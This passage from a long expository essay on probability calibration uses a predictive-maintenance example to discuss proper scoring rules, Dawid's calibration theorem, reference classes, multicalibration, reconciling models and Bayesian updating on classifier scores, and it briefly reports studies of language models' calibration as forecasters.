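| 5% for every machine | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, unrepaired | 0.1171 | 0.0429 | 0.1600 |
| 17.4% or 1.3%, repaired | 0 | 0.0429 | 0.0429 |
| 0 or 1, always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unrepaired classifier scores much worse than the constant forecaster, although its scores contain more information about the machines. Repair removes all its miscalibration and leaves the last term unchanged. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper rule splits into two parts in this way. Berta and colleagues point out that no repair that uses only the scores can reduce the second part, and that a repair that merges scores, as isotonic regression does, can increase it. They therefore rank repair methods by the change in the Brier score and not by calibration error, which a method could bring close to zero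 by replacing every score with the base rate.

Combining forecasts can also destroy calibration. DeGroot and Fienberg average the predictions of two calibrated forecasters, one who is always right and one who always states the base rate. In the engineer's fleet, the average would be 52.5% for every machine that fails and 2.5% for every machine that doesn't, so it isn't calibrated.

### Language models as forecasters

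Researchers now run the same tests on language models, which will state a probability for almost any yes-no question without being trained for it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four of them whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, and compared the answers with what happened. Every model's average forecast was below the actual completion rate of 75.4%, ranging from 65.8% for Claude to 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

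Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nevertheless had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, compared with 0.193 for a forecaster who stated the base rate. DeepSeek did worse than the base rate, at 0.223, because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Platt scaling lowered its score to 0.148. Claude's average forecast was the furthest from the actual rate, but Claude had the best score after recalibration, 0.091. Its original forecasts separated the two outcomes well but were too low on average, an error that recalibration can correct.

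When the researchers repeated a question, the forecast for a typical trial also moved by about 2 percentage points from run to run. In a subset of 150 trials, however, DeepSeek's answer jumped between 0 and 100% over six runs for about a fifth of the trials, so a single run is a poor guide to the model's calibration. The results may also overstate how well the models forecast, since a model that saw a trial's outcome in its training text can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

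*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a much larger error in the opposite direction. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers excluded eight that already had solutions and five with faulty wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87. If its probabilities had been calibrated, it would have solved at least about 43, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. One model can thus be too cautious about cancer trials while another is far too confident about its own mathematics, so a user can't assume that a calibration record on one kind of question applies to another.

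### The Bayesian who is certain of being calibrated

A Bayesian's own forecasts can be checked for calibration, just as a classifier's can. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that if she is coherent, she must be certain that her forecasts will pass this check in the long run.

Suppose the engineer states each day the probability that something in the factory will break down tomorrow, learns the outcome, and updates by Bayes' rule. A critic picks out some of the days to test her on. He may use any rule that relies only on what she knew when she made the forecast, such as "days on which she said about 30%" or "days after a breakdown". If the set of test days grows without limit, then according to her own prior, with probability 1,

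share of test days with a breakdown − average forecast on those days → 0

The reason is that, given everything she knows today, she expects tomorrow's error, the outcome minus the forecast, to average zero. Otherwise she would have stated a different number. Such errors tend to cancel out over many days. By a standard bound, she must give a probability of less than one in 1,000 to an average error of more than 10 percentage points in either direction over 400 test days.

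Suppose the gap occurs. On 400 days she said 30%, and there was a breakdown on only 20% of them. Her latest 30% already took the whole record into account, including her poor performance, so by her own reasoning there is nothing left to correct, even though it seems obvious that she should say something closer to 20% next time. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates her own sequential forecasts is incoherent. He still thinks she should recalibrate them. A reasonable person doesn't give zero probability to something that could well happen, and in practice forecasters often are miscalibrated. He writes that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence "is shaken".

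In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. To have the kind of prior Dawid describes, a forecaster would have to say in advance how she would respond to every possible future record, including scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet, which no human can do. If she could, she would already have decided what to do after 400 poor forecasts, and no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit. The theorem also requires that she learn the outcomes as she goes along. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under an extra condition.

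Other critics attacked the certainty itself. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that for any prior, some sequence of events would make its forecasts miscalibrated. In the simplest example, something in a factory breaks down exactly when the engineer's forecast is below 50%, so her forecasts below 50% are always too low and the rest are too high. (Forecasters who randomise can protect themselves in some versions of this game.) Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, went further and argued that such sequences are the normal case. If two players take turns extending an endless record of breakdowns, each adding as many days as they like, the second can always ruin the engineer's calibration, whatever the first does. Topologists call a property "typical" if the second player can force it in this way. So rationality seems to require the engineer to be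 certain that she will be calibrated, even though miscalibration is typical in this sense.

The standard Belot uses against Bayesians also counts against frequentists, so his argument is less damaging than it sounds. The second player can also keep the share of breakdowns from reaching a limit by adding long runs of breakdowns and then longer runs without any. Sequences with a limiting frequency are just as untypical as sequences on which a forecaster is calibrated, so a frequentist who defines probability as a limit can't use this standard against Bayesians without giving up his own definition. Some Bayesians avoid the certainty another way, by dropping the rule that lets them add up the probabilities of infinitely many alternatives. Dawid doubted that this would change his general conclusion.

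Some subjectivists deny that long-run frequencies matter here. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that a limiting frequency is irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. It redefines good calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, so that every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This removes the conflict, but it also makes calibration useless as a shared meaning, because no track record could count against a coherent forecaster.

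The engineer can avoid the problem as long as the forecasts come from a classifier, because the 0.8 on the screen isn't her opinion. When she finds that 17.4% of such machines fail and adopts that figure, she is learning from a record, and her own beliefs stay coherent. Dawid himself says that the dilemma would be harmless for a statistical system that people built and use only while it seems to work.

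### Counting events on a finite set

Dawid's theorem and the attacks on it concern endless sequences, which no factory has. Höltgen proposes a definition for finite ones. Predictions p₁, …, p_d are calibrated on a set of d events if

**p₁ + … + p_d = the number of those events that happen**

The predictions in a set can differ. If four machines get 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the predictions sum to 2, so they are calibrated if exactly two machines fail, no matter which two. If all the predictions are equal, they are calibrated when each one equals the share of events in the set, and some frequentists define probability as that share. Calibration in the usual sense requires the sum of the predictions to equal the number of events separately for each score.

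The condition alone is very weak. If someone gives a 0.9 probability of failure to a machine that keeps running and 0.1 to one that fails, the probabilities sum to 1 and one machine fails, so the predictions pass. The important choice is which sets of predictions must meet the condition. Höltgen chooses sets of equal *utility*, meaning events that matter equally to the decision-maker. If predictions are calibrated on those sets, she can work out her total utility in advance without knowing which of the events will happen.

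Take the engineer's repair costs again: $25,000 for an unforeseen failure, $5,000 for a repair that prevents one, and $500 for a needless intervention. With the repaired probabilities, she intervenes on the 230 machines at 17.4% and leaves the 770 at 1.3% alone. The predictions add up to 40 in one group and 10 in the other, so she expects to pay

40 × $5,000 + 190 × $500 + 10 × $25,000 = $545,000

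If 40 machines in the first group would have failed without a repair and 10 in the second do fail, she pays exactly this amount, whichever machines they are. She can calculate the cost of other policies in the same way. Leaving every machine alone would cost $1,250,000. Intervening on all of them, as someone who knows only the 5% base rate should, would cost $725,000. The extra refinement saves $180,000, even though it made only a tiny difference to the Brier score.

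Calibration on the fleet as a whole isn't enough for this. If the total is still 50 but 20 of the failures are in the first group and 30 in the second, the cost is $955,000. If the same fault costs far more in a hospital than in a workshop, she also needs calibration within each kind of site. A supplier who wants to serve users with different thresholds needs calibration above and below every threshold, which amounts to the usual definition, calibration at every score. Comparing all 2^d possible combinations of decisions about d machines would require perfect predictions.

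The engineer has to decide before she can count the outcomes, so she also needs a reason to think that the next set will be calibrated. Höltgen gives one that depends only on counting samples. Suppose that over some large population the predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average. Of all possible samples of 500 cases, fewer than 0.4% would show an average error below 5 points. A good record on 500 machines is therefore unlikely to mislead her about the population it came from. The argument applies to next month's machines only if they resemble a draw from the same population, which arithmetic cannot guarantee.

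Höltgen agrees with Bayesians that there are no true probabilities to discover. But he doesn't base probabilities on degrees of belief, and he replaces the demand for coherence with calibration, from which he derives the laws of probability. In the betting argument, ticket prices of 80 and 30 cents guaranteed a loss. Read as predictions, they guarantee an error in a count, because they add up to 1.1 when exactly one of the two events will happen. Höltgen agrees with frequentists that observed counts justify a probability, but he rejects both the endless sequence and the belief that each event has one correct reference class.

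Each side has to give something up to accept this account. A subjective Bayesian must accept that an opinion can be criticized even if it is coherent. A frequentist can still rely on counts but must accept that two calibrated methods may give the same machine probabilities of 5% and 17%, and that no further fact decides between them. Höltgen admits that the account is weakest for a few grave decisions, such as a patient's choice of cancer treatment, because calibration is too much to hope for on so small a set. A method's good record still gives the patient some reason to rely on its prediction, though not a strong one.

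### Predictions that change the outcome

The calculation of the engineer's costs assumed that we can count the machines that *would have* failed without a repair. But once she has repaired a machine, the ordinary records show only that it kept running.

This can make a good classifier look bad. If she repairs all 230 machines scored at 17.4% and none of them fails, the classifier will appear in a later check to have greatly exaggerated the risk. An analyst who recalibrates it on these records will lower the score to almost zero, and the engineer will then stop repairing such machines until they start to fail again.

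The opposite error is more dangerous because a calibration check does not detect it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict death within a year, and its doctors reserve a demanding treatment for patients who seem likely to survive. The model predicts a 90% chance of death for each of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. The doctors therefore withhold the treatment, and 90 patients die. With the treatment, 60 would have died. The prediction was calibrated, but the decision based on it led to 30 more deaths. Retraining on the new records would produce the same 90%, because they contain no treated patients of this kind.

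A good record from before the hospital adopted the model doesn't settle the matter either. If the model was calibrated for these patients when everyone received the treatment, and still is now that nobody does, then withholding the treatment hasn't changed how many of them die.

The remedy is to state which action each probability is conditional on. "17% if nobody services it" and "1% if somebody does" are different predictions, and a decision requires both. When Höltgen compares two policies, he gives each its own set of predictions and assumes that both sets are calibrated. Ordinary records can't establish that, because they show each machine under only one policy. The engineer could leave a random sample of the high-scoring machines unserviced and count the failures. But each machine in the sample would add about $3,100 to her costs on average, and she would need about 55 of them to estimate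 the share that fail to within 10 percentage points, for a total of roughly $170,000. It would be much cheaper to have the mechanics inspect the parts they remove and record which ones were about to fail.

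## What can a probability mean for an event that happens only once?

Calibration is a property of predictions about sets of machines, but the engineer has to decide about one machine. An *individual probability* is a probability assigned to a particular event that can happen only once, such as the failure of this machine in these 30 days. Bayesians and frequentists can both explain how to count failures in a group, but it is harder to explain how that count relates to a single machine in it.

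### One machine, several groups

The obvious way to find the machine's probability of failure is to calculate what fraction of similar machines failed. The group used for this calculation is called the *reference class*. Suppose that 5% of the whole fleet fails within 30 days, but the rate is 12% for one make and 2% for machines serviced last month. The engineer's machine is of that make and was serviced last month. At the repair costs given earlier, intervention is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 2.4%, so she should intervene if she uses the rate for the make, but leave the machine running if she uses the rate for recently serviced machines.

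She would prefer to count recently serviced machines of that make, but hers may be the only one. If she counts only machines that match hers in every respect, she will find no others. This is the *reference class problem*. A case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the data do not determine which group to use.

She could assume that make and service are independent given the outcome. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, 2.6 and 0.39, would then bring her back to about 5%. But she has no records of this combination to check the assumption against. A classifier makes such assumptions automatically, because its features and the form of its rule determine which past machines influence the prediction for hers.

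### From the group to the individual

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of relating individual risks to frequencies. One starts from a group's frequency and tries to derive a risk for a member. His example is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in the New York Times in 2013 about why she had chosen a preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. She added that the risk is different for each woman, so she seems to have understood the 87% as her own. But it was a figure for a group, and apparently the top of a range. Dawid traces it to the website of the genetic-testing company Myriad Genetics, which gave people with a mutation in either of two genes a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70.

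A strict frequentist could apply a group's frequency to Jolie only if its members were alike in every relevant respect, which nobody believes about carriers of a mutation. A Bayesian needs only to judge the cases *exchangeable*, which means that she would give any series of results the same probability if the cases were shuffled. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of cases exchangeable must believe that the share in which the event happens will approach a limit. If she then learns the limit and nothing else, she must adopt it as her probability for each case. She may know that carriers differ, as long as she can't tell which of them are at higher risk. Once she learns something relevant about one carrier, such as a family history of early cancer, she can no longer use the group's figure for that carrier.

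Exchangeability can also justify two different probabilities for the same event. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Someone who regards Karl's exams as exchangeable can use his failure rate in other subjects, perhaps 10%, while someone who regards the students as exchangeable can use other students' failure rate in statistics, perhaps 40%. The engineer has the same choice between her machine's own history and this month's record for other machines. Dawid notes that one can in principle use both kinds of data, but the method requires advanced mathematics and is hard to carry out.

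Even an endless record for one machine might not reveal its risk today. Dawid describes an urn with one red and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. Yet the long-run share of red can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, because early draws influence later ones. A machine whose breakdowns leave lasting damage could behave similarly. Its long-run failure rate would then depend partly on chance events that haven't happened yet.

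Some psychologists have tried to express the difference between group and individual predictions as a margin of error. Hart, Michie and Cooke used a card game in which the player wins 75% of deals. They gave a 95% interval for the win rate of 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals, and of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid objects that the win rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, so an interval doesn't help describe how it varies. The 75% already expresses the uncertainty about the next deal.

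Höltgen thinks that Jolie and her doctors were right to take 87% as her own risk, as long as they understood it as a figure that a model constructed rather than a fact discovered about her. But two calibrated models can give different probabilities for the same case, so she could also have called 60% her own risk if another calibrated model had produced that figure.

### Why outcomes cannot reveal individual probabilities

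No amount of data can show which individual probabilities are correct. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) explains why with an example of two worlds that we could not tell apart from data. In one, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In the other, God chose before time began which random half of the days would have rain, so rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest.

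Over three days there are eight possible records, from "rain, rain, rain" to "dry, dry, dry", and each has a probability of 1/8 in either world. A record of any other length is also equally probable in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. No record will change a Bayesian's odds between the two worlds, and a frequentist can't design a test that distinguishes them. Someone would have to observe the same day many times to tell them apart.

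*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. We can estimate this average from the outcomes in a sample, even if nobody can observe the individual risks. But many different sets of individual risks have the same average.

Suppose that half of the machines in a fleet have a 1% chance of failing each month and the other half have a 9% chance, and that nobody can tell them apart. In the first month, 5% fail. If nobody replaces the failed machines, the monthly rate among the survivors drops to 3.1% after a year because most of the fragile machines have failed, even though no machine has become safer. The same falling rate would appear if every machine had started at 5% and gradually improved. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) therefore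 warns against reading an observed failure rate as an individual's risk. That reading assumes that everyone with the same recorded features is subject to the same process, which the data rarely justify.

Evidence can still refute a claim about individual probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives every day a 1/2 chance of rain, while a second gives each day either 90% or 10% and turns out to be calibrated. The second forecaster will have a much lower squared error, which could not happen if 1/2 were the right probability every day. The first forecaster will then have to give up that claim.

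### From the individual to the group

In Dawid's other direction, we start with a probability for each case, however the forecaster arrived at it, and check what these probabilities imply about groups. Ordinary calibration is one such check, but it can be too weak. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. She is calibrated over all the days, but if we look only at every second day, it rains either always or never.

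Dawid therefore requires calibration on every set of cases that the critic in his 1982 theorem could pick out. But that test concerns endless sequences, and, as Oakes showed, every method of forecasting fails it on some of them. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a version for finite data, *multicalibration*. An analyst chooses a list of groups, which may overlap, and requires that for every group G on the list and every score s,

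**P(event | case is in G, score = s) ≈ s**

A weaker requirement, *multi-accuracy*, is that the average prediction in each group should match the share of cases in that group where the event happened. The engineer then doesn't have to choose between make and service, because she can put both groups on the list and use only predictions that agree with both records.

This narrows the choice of predictions, but it doesn't always leave just one. Take a factory with equal numbers of machines in four categories, where a service protects make A but damages the seals of make B. The shares that fail within 30 days are:

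| | Serviced last month | Not serviced |
|---|---|---|
| Make A | 1% | 9% |
| Make B | 9% | 1% |

The failure rate is 5% for each of the two makes, for the serviced machines and for the unserviced machines. One classifier predicts a 5% chance of failure for every machine, and another predicts the figure in the table for each machine. Both are multicalibrated if the list contains only these four groups. But anyone who uses the first classifier will repair every machine, while the second will lead them to leave half of the machines running.

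Adding the four combinations to the list would expose the error in the first classifier, but this soon becomes impossible with many features. Twenty yes-no features have more than a million combinations, and most of them will match no past machine.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* replaces the list of groups with a class of tests. Someone picks a machine at random and gives the tester either its real outcome or a simulated one. To simulate an outcome, a computer makes the machine "fail" with the probability that the classifier gave it. Each test is a program that returns 1 or 0. The predictions are *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every test in the class,

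**|P(test returns 1 on a real outcome) − P(test returns 1 on a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε**

where ε is a small number chosen in advance. In the factory with four categories, take the classifier that gives every machine 5%. A test that returns 1 for "make A and failed" does so for 2.5% of machines with either kind of outcome, so it can't tell them apart. A test that returns 1 for "make A, serviced and failed" does so for 0.25% of machines with real outcomes and 1.25% with simulated ones. If ε is half a percentage point, the classifier fails.

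Tests can also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. The paper illustrates four levels with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival:

- **No access:** the board receives patients' files with real or simulated outcomes.
- **Sample access:** it also receives the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- **Oracle access:** it can ask for a prediction for any patient, for example to see how the program treats someone similar.
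- **Code access:** it can read the program itself.

More access to the classifier makes errors easier to detect. Suppose a faulty classifier swaps the figures in the table, predicting 9% where 1% fail and 1% where 9% fail. Its average prediction is still 5% for each make and for serviced and unserviced machines, so tests that use only those groups will miss the error. A test that uses the predictions can detect it by returning 1 for "predicted 9% and failed", which happens for 0.5% of machines with real outcomes and 4.5% with simulated ones.

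The paper proves that no access corresponds closely to multi-accuracy, and sample access to multicalibration. At these two levels, a predictor can pass without being much more complicated than the tests. At the other two levels, the predictor can become enormous as ε shrinks, and under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, no construction can avoid this. Passing an audit by queries is therefore much harder than passing an audit of past predictions. The paper argues from this result that if courts rely on risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the program.

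This gives the engineer's 17% a meaning that doesn't depend on whether the outcome is already fixed. If no test in the class can distinguish failures simulated from the classifier's predictions from real ones, nobody restricted to those tests can refute the 17%. A frequentist can accept this because each test compares frequencies. A Bayesian can accept it as a good reason to rely on the classifier if she knows nothing that the tests leave out. But the meaning depends on the class of tests. If the factory installs a new sensor, a test that uses its readings may refute predictions that passed all the old tests.

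### Making two models agree

Models of similar accuracy can still make very different predictions for the same case, a problem known as *predictive multiplicity*. Roth and colleagues argue that people who accept the same data need not be left with much of this disagreement, because they can use it to find an error.

Suppose the engineer has a classifier that uses vibration, and a colleague has one that uses oil chemistry. They also have records of 1,000 machines that neither of them used for training. They decide to tolerate differences of up to 10 percentage points, and to stop once fewer than 5% of the machines have larger ones. Their predictions are as follows:

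| | Vibration model higher | Oil model higher | Models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| Vibration model's prediction | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Oil model's prediction | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Machines that failed | 24 (12%) | 6 (6%) | 20 (2.9%) |

One round of the procedure goes like this:

1. Find the machines on which the predictions differ by more than 10 points. There are 300.
2. Divide them according to which model gave the higher prediction, which makes groups of 200 and 100.
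3. In each group, compare the share of machines that failed with each model's average prediction.
4. For each model and group, multiply the group's share of all machines by the square of the gap, and choose the largest result. Here it is the vibration model on the 200 machines, with 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.00648.
5. Correct that model by the size of the gap throughout the group. The vibration model's predictions fall by 18 points, from 30% to 12%.

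In the next round, the oil model's predictions for the other 100 machines fall from 20% to 6%. The models now differ by no more than 2 points on any machine, so the procedure stops.

The comparison in step 3 always finds an error, because the two average predictions in a group differ by more than 10 points and the true share can't be within 5 points of both. The correction also always reduces the model's squared error. Let f be a prediction, let y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let Δ be the share that failed minus the average prediction. Adding Δ to f reduces the squared error on one machine by

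(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The average of y − f over the group is Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Multiplying by the group's share of all machines gives the reduction for the whole set, which is the quantity in step 4.

Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Let ε now be the tolerated difference and α the share of disputed cases at which the procedure stops. Until then, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the cases and one of the models is wrong by at least ε/2 there, so each round removes at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round the corrections slightly, which may cost up to half of this. They conclude that

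**number of rounds ≤ (sum of the two models' initial squared errors) × 16 / (αε²)**

The two models here start with squared errors of 0.053 and 0.048, so the limit is about 3,200 rounds, though two were enough. At the start, neither model did better than predicting 5% for every machine, which gives a squared error of 0.0475. Both end at about 0.046.

The corrected models may no longer be of the original type. If both engineers had used logistic regression, the result would be a logistic regression with adjustments in certain regions. Roth and colleagues think other researchers encounter so much predictive multiplicity because they look for the best models within a fixed type, which rules out the corrections that would make the models agree.

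### How the procedure performs

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the first experiments. They trained pairs of models on five datasets common in fairness research, including records of reoffending and credit. They kept pairs with similar squared errors whose predictions differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. In 4,517 runs, the procedure took at most seven rounds, although the limit given by the formula ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement on fresh test cases nearly always fell to zero.

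The order in which someone reconciles more than two models affects the result. On one dataset, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146. Two teams with the same models and data could therefore end up with different predictions, which they would then have to reconcile too.

The guarantee for cases outside the sample is less practical than these results suggest. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it takes about 2,000 cases to estimate the failure rate to within 10 percentage points in one group that makes up 5% of the population. Guaranteeing agreement on about 90% of the population takes about 800,000. Roth and colleagues consider this number small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models, but few factories have that many machines. The experiments suggest that far fewer cases are usually enough.

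Roth and colleagues propose setting aside one sample of records for testing many challenges to a model. Anyone can name a group, such as machines with squealing bearings if the records mention squealing, and a program corrects the model if its average prediction for that group is too far from the outcomes. The program adds random noise to these comparisons so that repeated challenges don't fit the model to chance patterns in the sample. The number of challenges it can handle grows exponentially with the sample size.

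Separately trained models can also come to agree without any such exchange. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity:

average squared difference between two models = 2 × (error of one + error of the other − 2 × error of their average)

where "error" means squared error. If averaging two models hardly improves on them, they can't differ much. For several common methods, Eaton and colleagues show that separately trained models will nearly agree once making them larger, for example by doubling the size of a neural network, barely reduces their error.

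Behzad and colleagues also adapted the reconciliation procedure to estimates of an action's effect. Two models may disagree, for example, about how much servicing a machine would lower its probability of failure. The adapted procedure worked well on two datasets, but it assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case was treated is unrelated to how it would have fared with or without treatment. This assumption fails if a factory services the machines its mechanics worry about and doesn't record the reasons for their worries.

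### Does agreement reconcile the two schools?

Roth and colleagues say that two people who follow the procedure must end up agreeing about individual probabilities, whatever their philosophy of probability. A frequentist has little to object to in the steps, since they use only measured shares, but may still say that the final numbers describe all machines with the same recorded features rather than this machine. Roth and colleagues reply that we can add whatever is missing to the record, even the position of every molecule, without weakening the guarantee. This answers the objection that the record is too crude, but it doesn't turn a statement about 90% or 99% of a population into a statement about one member.

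Bayesians need the procedure less. If two of them share a prior and the same data, Bayes' rule already gives them the same posterior. If their priors differ, following the procedure means replacing their own opinions with an observed share. With 24 failures among 200 machines, this changes little for a Bayesian who initially considered all failure shares equally likely, because she would arrive at 12.4%, close to the corrected 12%. With one failure among five machines, she would arrive at 29% instead of 20%, and would have no reason to accept the correction.

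Two models can also agree without being right. If neither has any information about cracked shafts, both may give a machine with a cracked shaft a probability of 5%, and the procedure won't correct either one. Eaton and colleagues likewise note that separately trained models can agree closely while both are inaccurate.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin tested this in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), using 25 good models on each of four datasets. Their version of the procedure made pairs of models disagree 91% to 99.8% less often. The average gap between the predictions and the outcomes of similar cases fell by only 1% to 5%, or by 6% to 14% when they also corrected each model using outcomes of nearby cases. However, this gap is a poor guide to how much shared error remained. They measured it by absolute differences, which favour predictions close to 0 or 1, and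 simple majority voting reduced it by up to 29%.

The procedure also requires a data source that both sides accept. If the engineer counts only machines that broke as failures, and her colleague includes those that mechanics removed as a precaution, they will measure different failure rates in the disputed group. The procedure will not help much either if one of them thinks next month's machines will differ from those in the records. Both disagreements are about which cases to count, much like the reference class problem.

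Finally, the models will still differ on a few cases. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models still give different answers. They admit they can say nothing about his true probability. But because there are so few people like him, an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them. Similarly, the engineer can send a mechanic to inspect every machine on which the models still disagree.

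Dawid accepts a similar limit. He would state his own betting probability for the case and invite others to judge him by his record, but not by how close he came to an objective individual risk, because he thinks no such risk exists. He also points out that using more detail makes a forecast harder to test. If the engineer takes account of the make, the recent service and the squealing bearing, she will have few or no similar machines to check her prediction against. Using only the make would let her test it on hundreds of machines, but she would be ignoring the service and the bearing.

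## How should a Bayesian update on a probability that a classifier reports?

A Bayesian can use a classifier without first deciding whether individual probabilities exist. She can treat the 0.8 it reports as an observation, like the reading on a pressure gauge, and ask how much more often it appears before a failure than before 30 days without one. Statisticians worked out how to do this for human experts' opinions, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and much of their work carries over to classifiers.

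### The report as an observation

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes an investigator who hears someone else's probability q for an event. In its "external" approach, she treats q as data and multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the report, P(report of q | event) ÷ P(report of q | no event).

Only the investigator's own probabilities have to be coherent. The report q can come from a person who is biased or confused about probability, or from a program with no beliefs. The investigator updates using the likelihood ratio, which describes how the reports relate to the outcomes.

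Their worked example uses log-odds. The investigator gives even odds to rain tomorrow. She expects a forecaster's log-odds to average 1 before a rainy day and −1 before a dry one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She also allows for an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, because people find it hard to put their beliefs into numbers, so the total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If both distributions are normal, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the reported log-odds times the difference between the means, divided by the variance. Here that is 2/1.25, or 1.6, times the reported log-odds. If the forecaster reports 67%, her probability of rain therefore becomes 75%, and if he reports 82%, it becomes 92%. She is more confident than the forecaster because she considers him too cautious.

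The investigator would take the forecaster's number at face value if the variance were equal to the difference between the means. Lindley and colleagues knew of no simple interpretation of this condition, but calibrated likelihood ratios must also meet it when their logarithms are normally distributed. When the prior odds are even and the means are equally far from zero, the investigator adopts the forecaster's number if and only if she considers him calibrated.

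A miscalibrated report can still be useful. Suppose it rains on only half of the days to which a meteorologist gives a 2/3 chance of rain. Lindley and colleagues advise the listener to treat his 2/3 as 1/2. If it rains on one day in ten in that region, hearing "2/3" should still raise her probability of rain from 1/10 to 1/2.

DeGroot and Fienberg describe a forecaster by two functions: how often he makes each prediction, and how probable the event is when he makes it. They list three ways to interpret them: as limits over an endless series of days, as frequencies in a finite record, or as the subjective probabilities of an observer who is comparing forecasters. They choose the third, though they admit they sometimes use the language of the first. A frequentist could choose either of the first two interpretations without changing any of DeGroot and Fienberg's algebra.

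### When to adopt the number

In *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) ask when a listener should adopt someone else's probability. They define a listener's expert as someone who started with the same beliefs as the listener and has since learned more.

The listener should adopt such an expert's probability even if she never finds out what the expert learned. Suppose the expert reports 17%. Many findings might have led to that report, but each would also give the listener a probability of 17% if she knew it. Her average over them is therefore 17%.

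A classifier doesn't start with anyone's beliefs, but Dawid and colleagues also prove that, conversely, a listener who is willing to adopt a source's probabilities unchanged can treat the source as if it had started with her beliefs and then received extra information. They call this willingness probability calibration and distinguish it from calibration in the frequency sense, which has the same mathematical form. A Bayesian can move from a good record to trust in the next forecast if she judges the next case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

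So the engineer should adopt the classifier's number if she believes it is calibrated for machines like hers and she knows nothing relevant that the classifier lacked. The 0.8 fails the first condition because the classifier's training table had the wrong base rate for her fleet. The corrected 17% meets that condition if the correction's assumptions hold. But if she has heard the bearing squeal, she has relevant evidence that the classifier lacked, and she still needs to update on it.

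### Adding an inspection

Suppose a mechanic inspects the machine and reports wear. He reports wear in 60% of machines that go on to fail and 20% of those that don't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The engineer's corrected odds of failure are 4/19. If the inspection and the score are independent given the outcome, her new odds are

4/19 × 3 = 12/19

which is a probability of 12/31, or about 39%.

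Independence is a strong assumption here. If the mechanic judges wear mainly by feeling how much the casing shakes, he is using the same vibration that the sensors record. In the fleet of 1,000 machines that all score 0.8 or 0.2, 230 score 0.8, and 40 of those fail. The table compares two mechanics who report wear equally often in the fleet as a whole, among both failing and healthy machines:

| Among the 230 machines that score 0.8 | Independent inspection | Inspection that relies on vibration |
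|---|---|---|
| Failing machines with reported wear | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Healthy machines with reported wear | 38 of 190 | 95 of 190 |
| Probability of failure after a report of wear | 39% | 23% |

The second mechanic's report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 once the engineer knows the score. If she multiplies her odds by 3 instead, she counts the vibration twice. A mechanic who looked at the screen first and reported wear whenever it showed 0.8 would add no information, and the engineer's probability should stay at 17%.

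Two sources can also share a prior. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view. *Combining Expert Judgments* later gave a simple rule for a quantity on a continuous scale, such as the number of days until a breakdown. The Bayesian multiplies a calibrated expert's probabilities by her own, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

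For a yes-no question, the equivalent is to multiply the two odds. This works for the engineer's prior odds of 1/19 and the uncorrected score's odds of 4, because the classifier's training table had even odds. It fails if both numbers already include the fleet's base rate. Suppose the mechanic starts from 5%, finds wear, and reports a probability of about 14%, or odds of 3/19. Multiplying those odds by the classifier's corrected odds of 4/19 gives a probability of about 3%, which is below the base rate, even though the wear and the score are both evidence of trouble.

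Dawid and colleagues give the correct rule for sources that are independent given the outcome:
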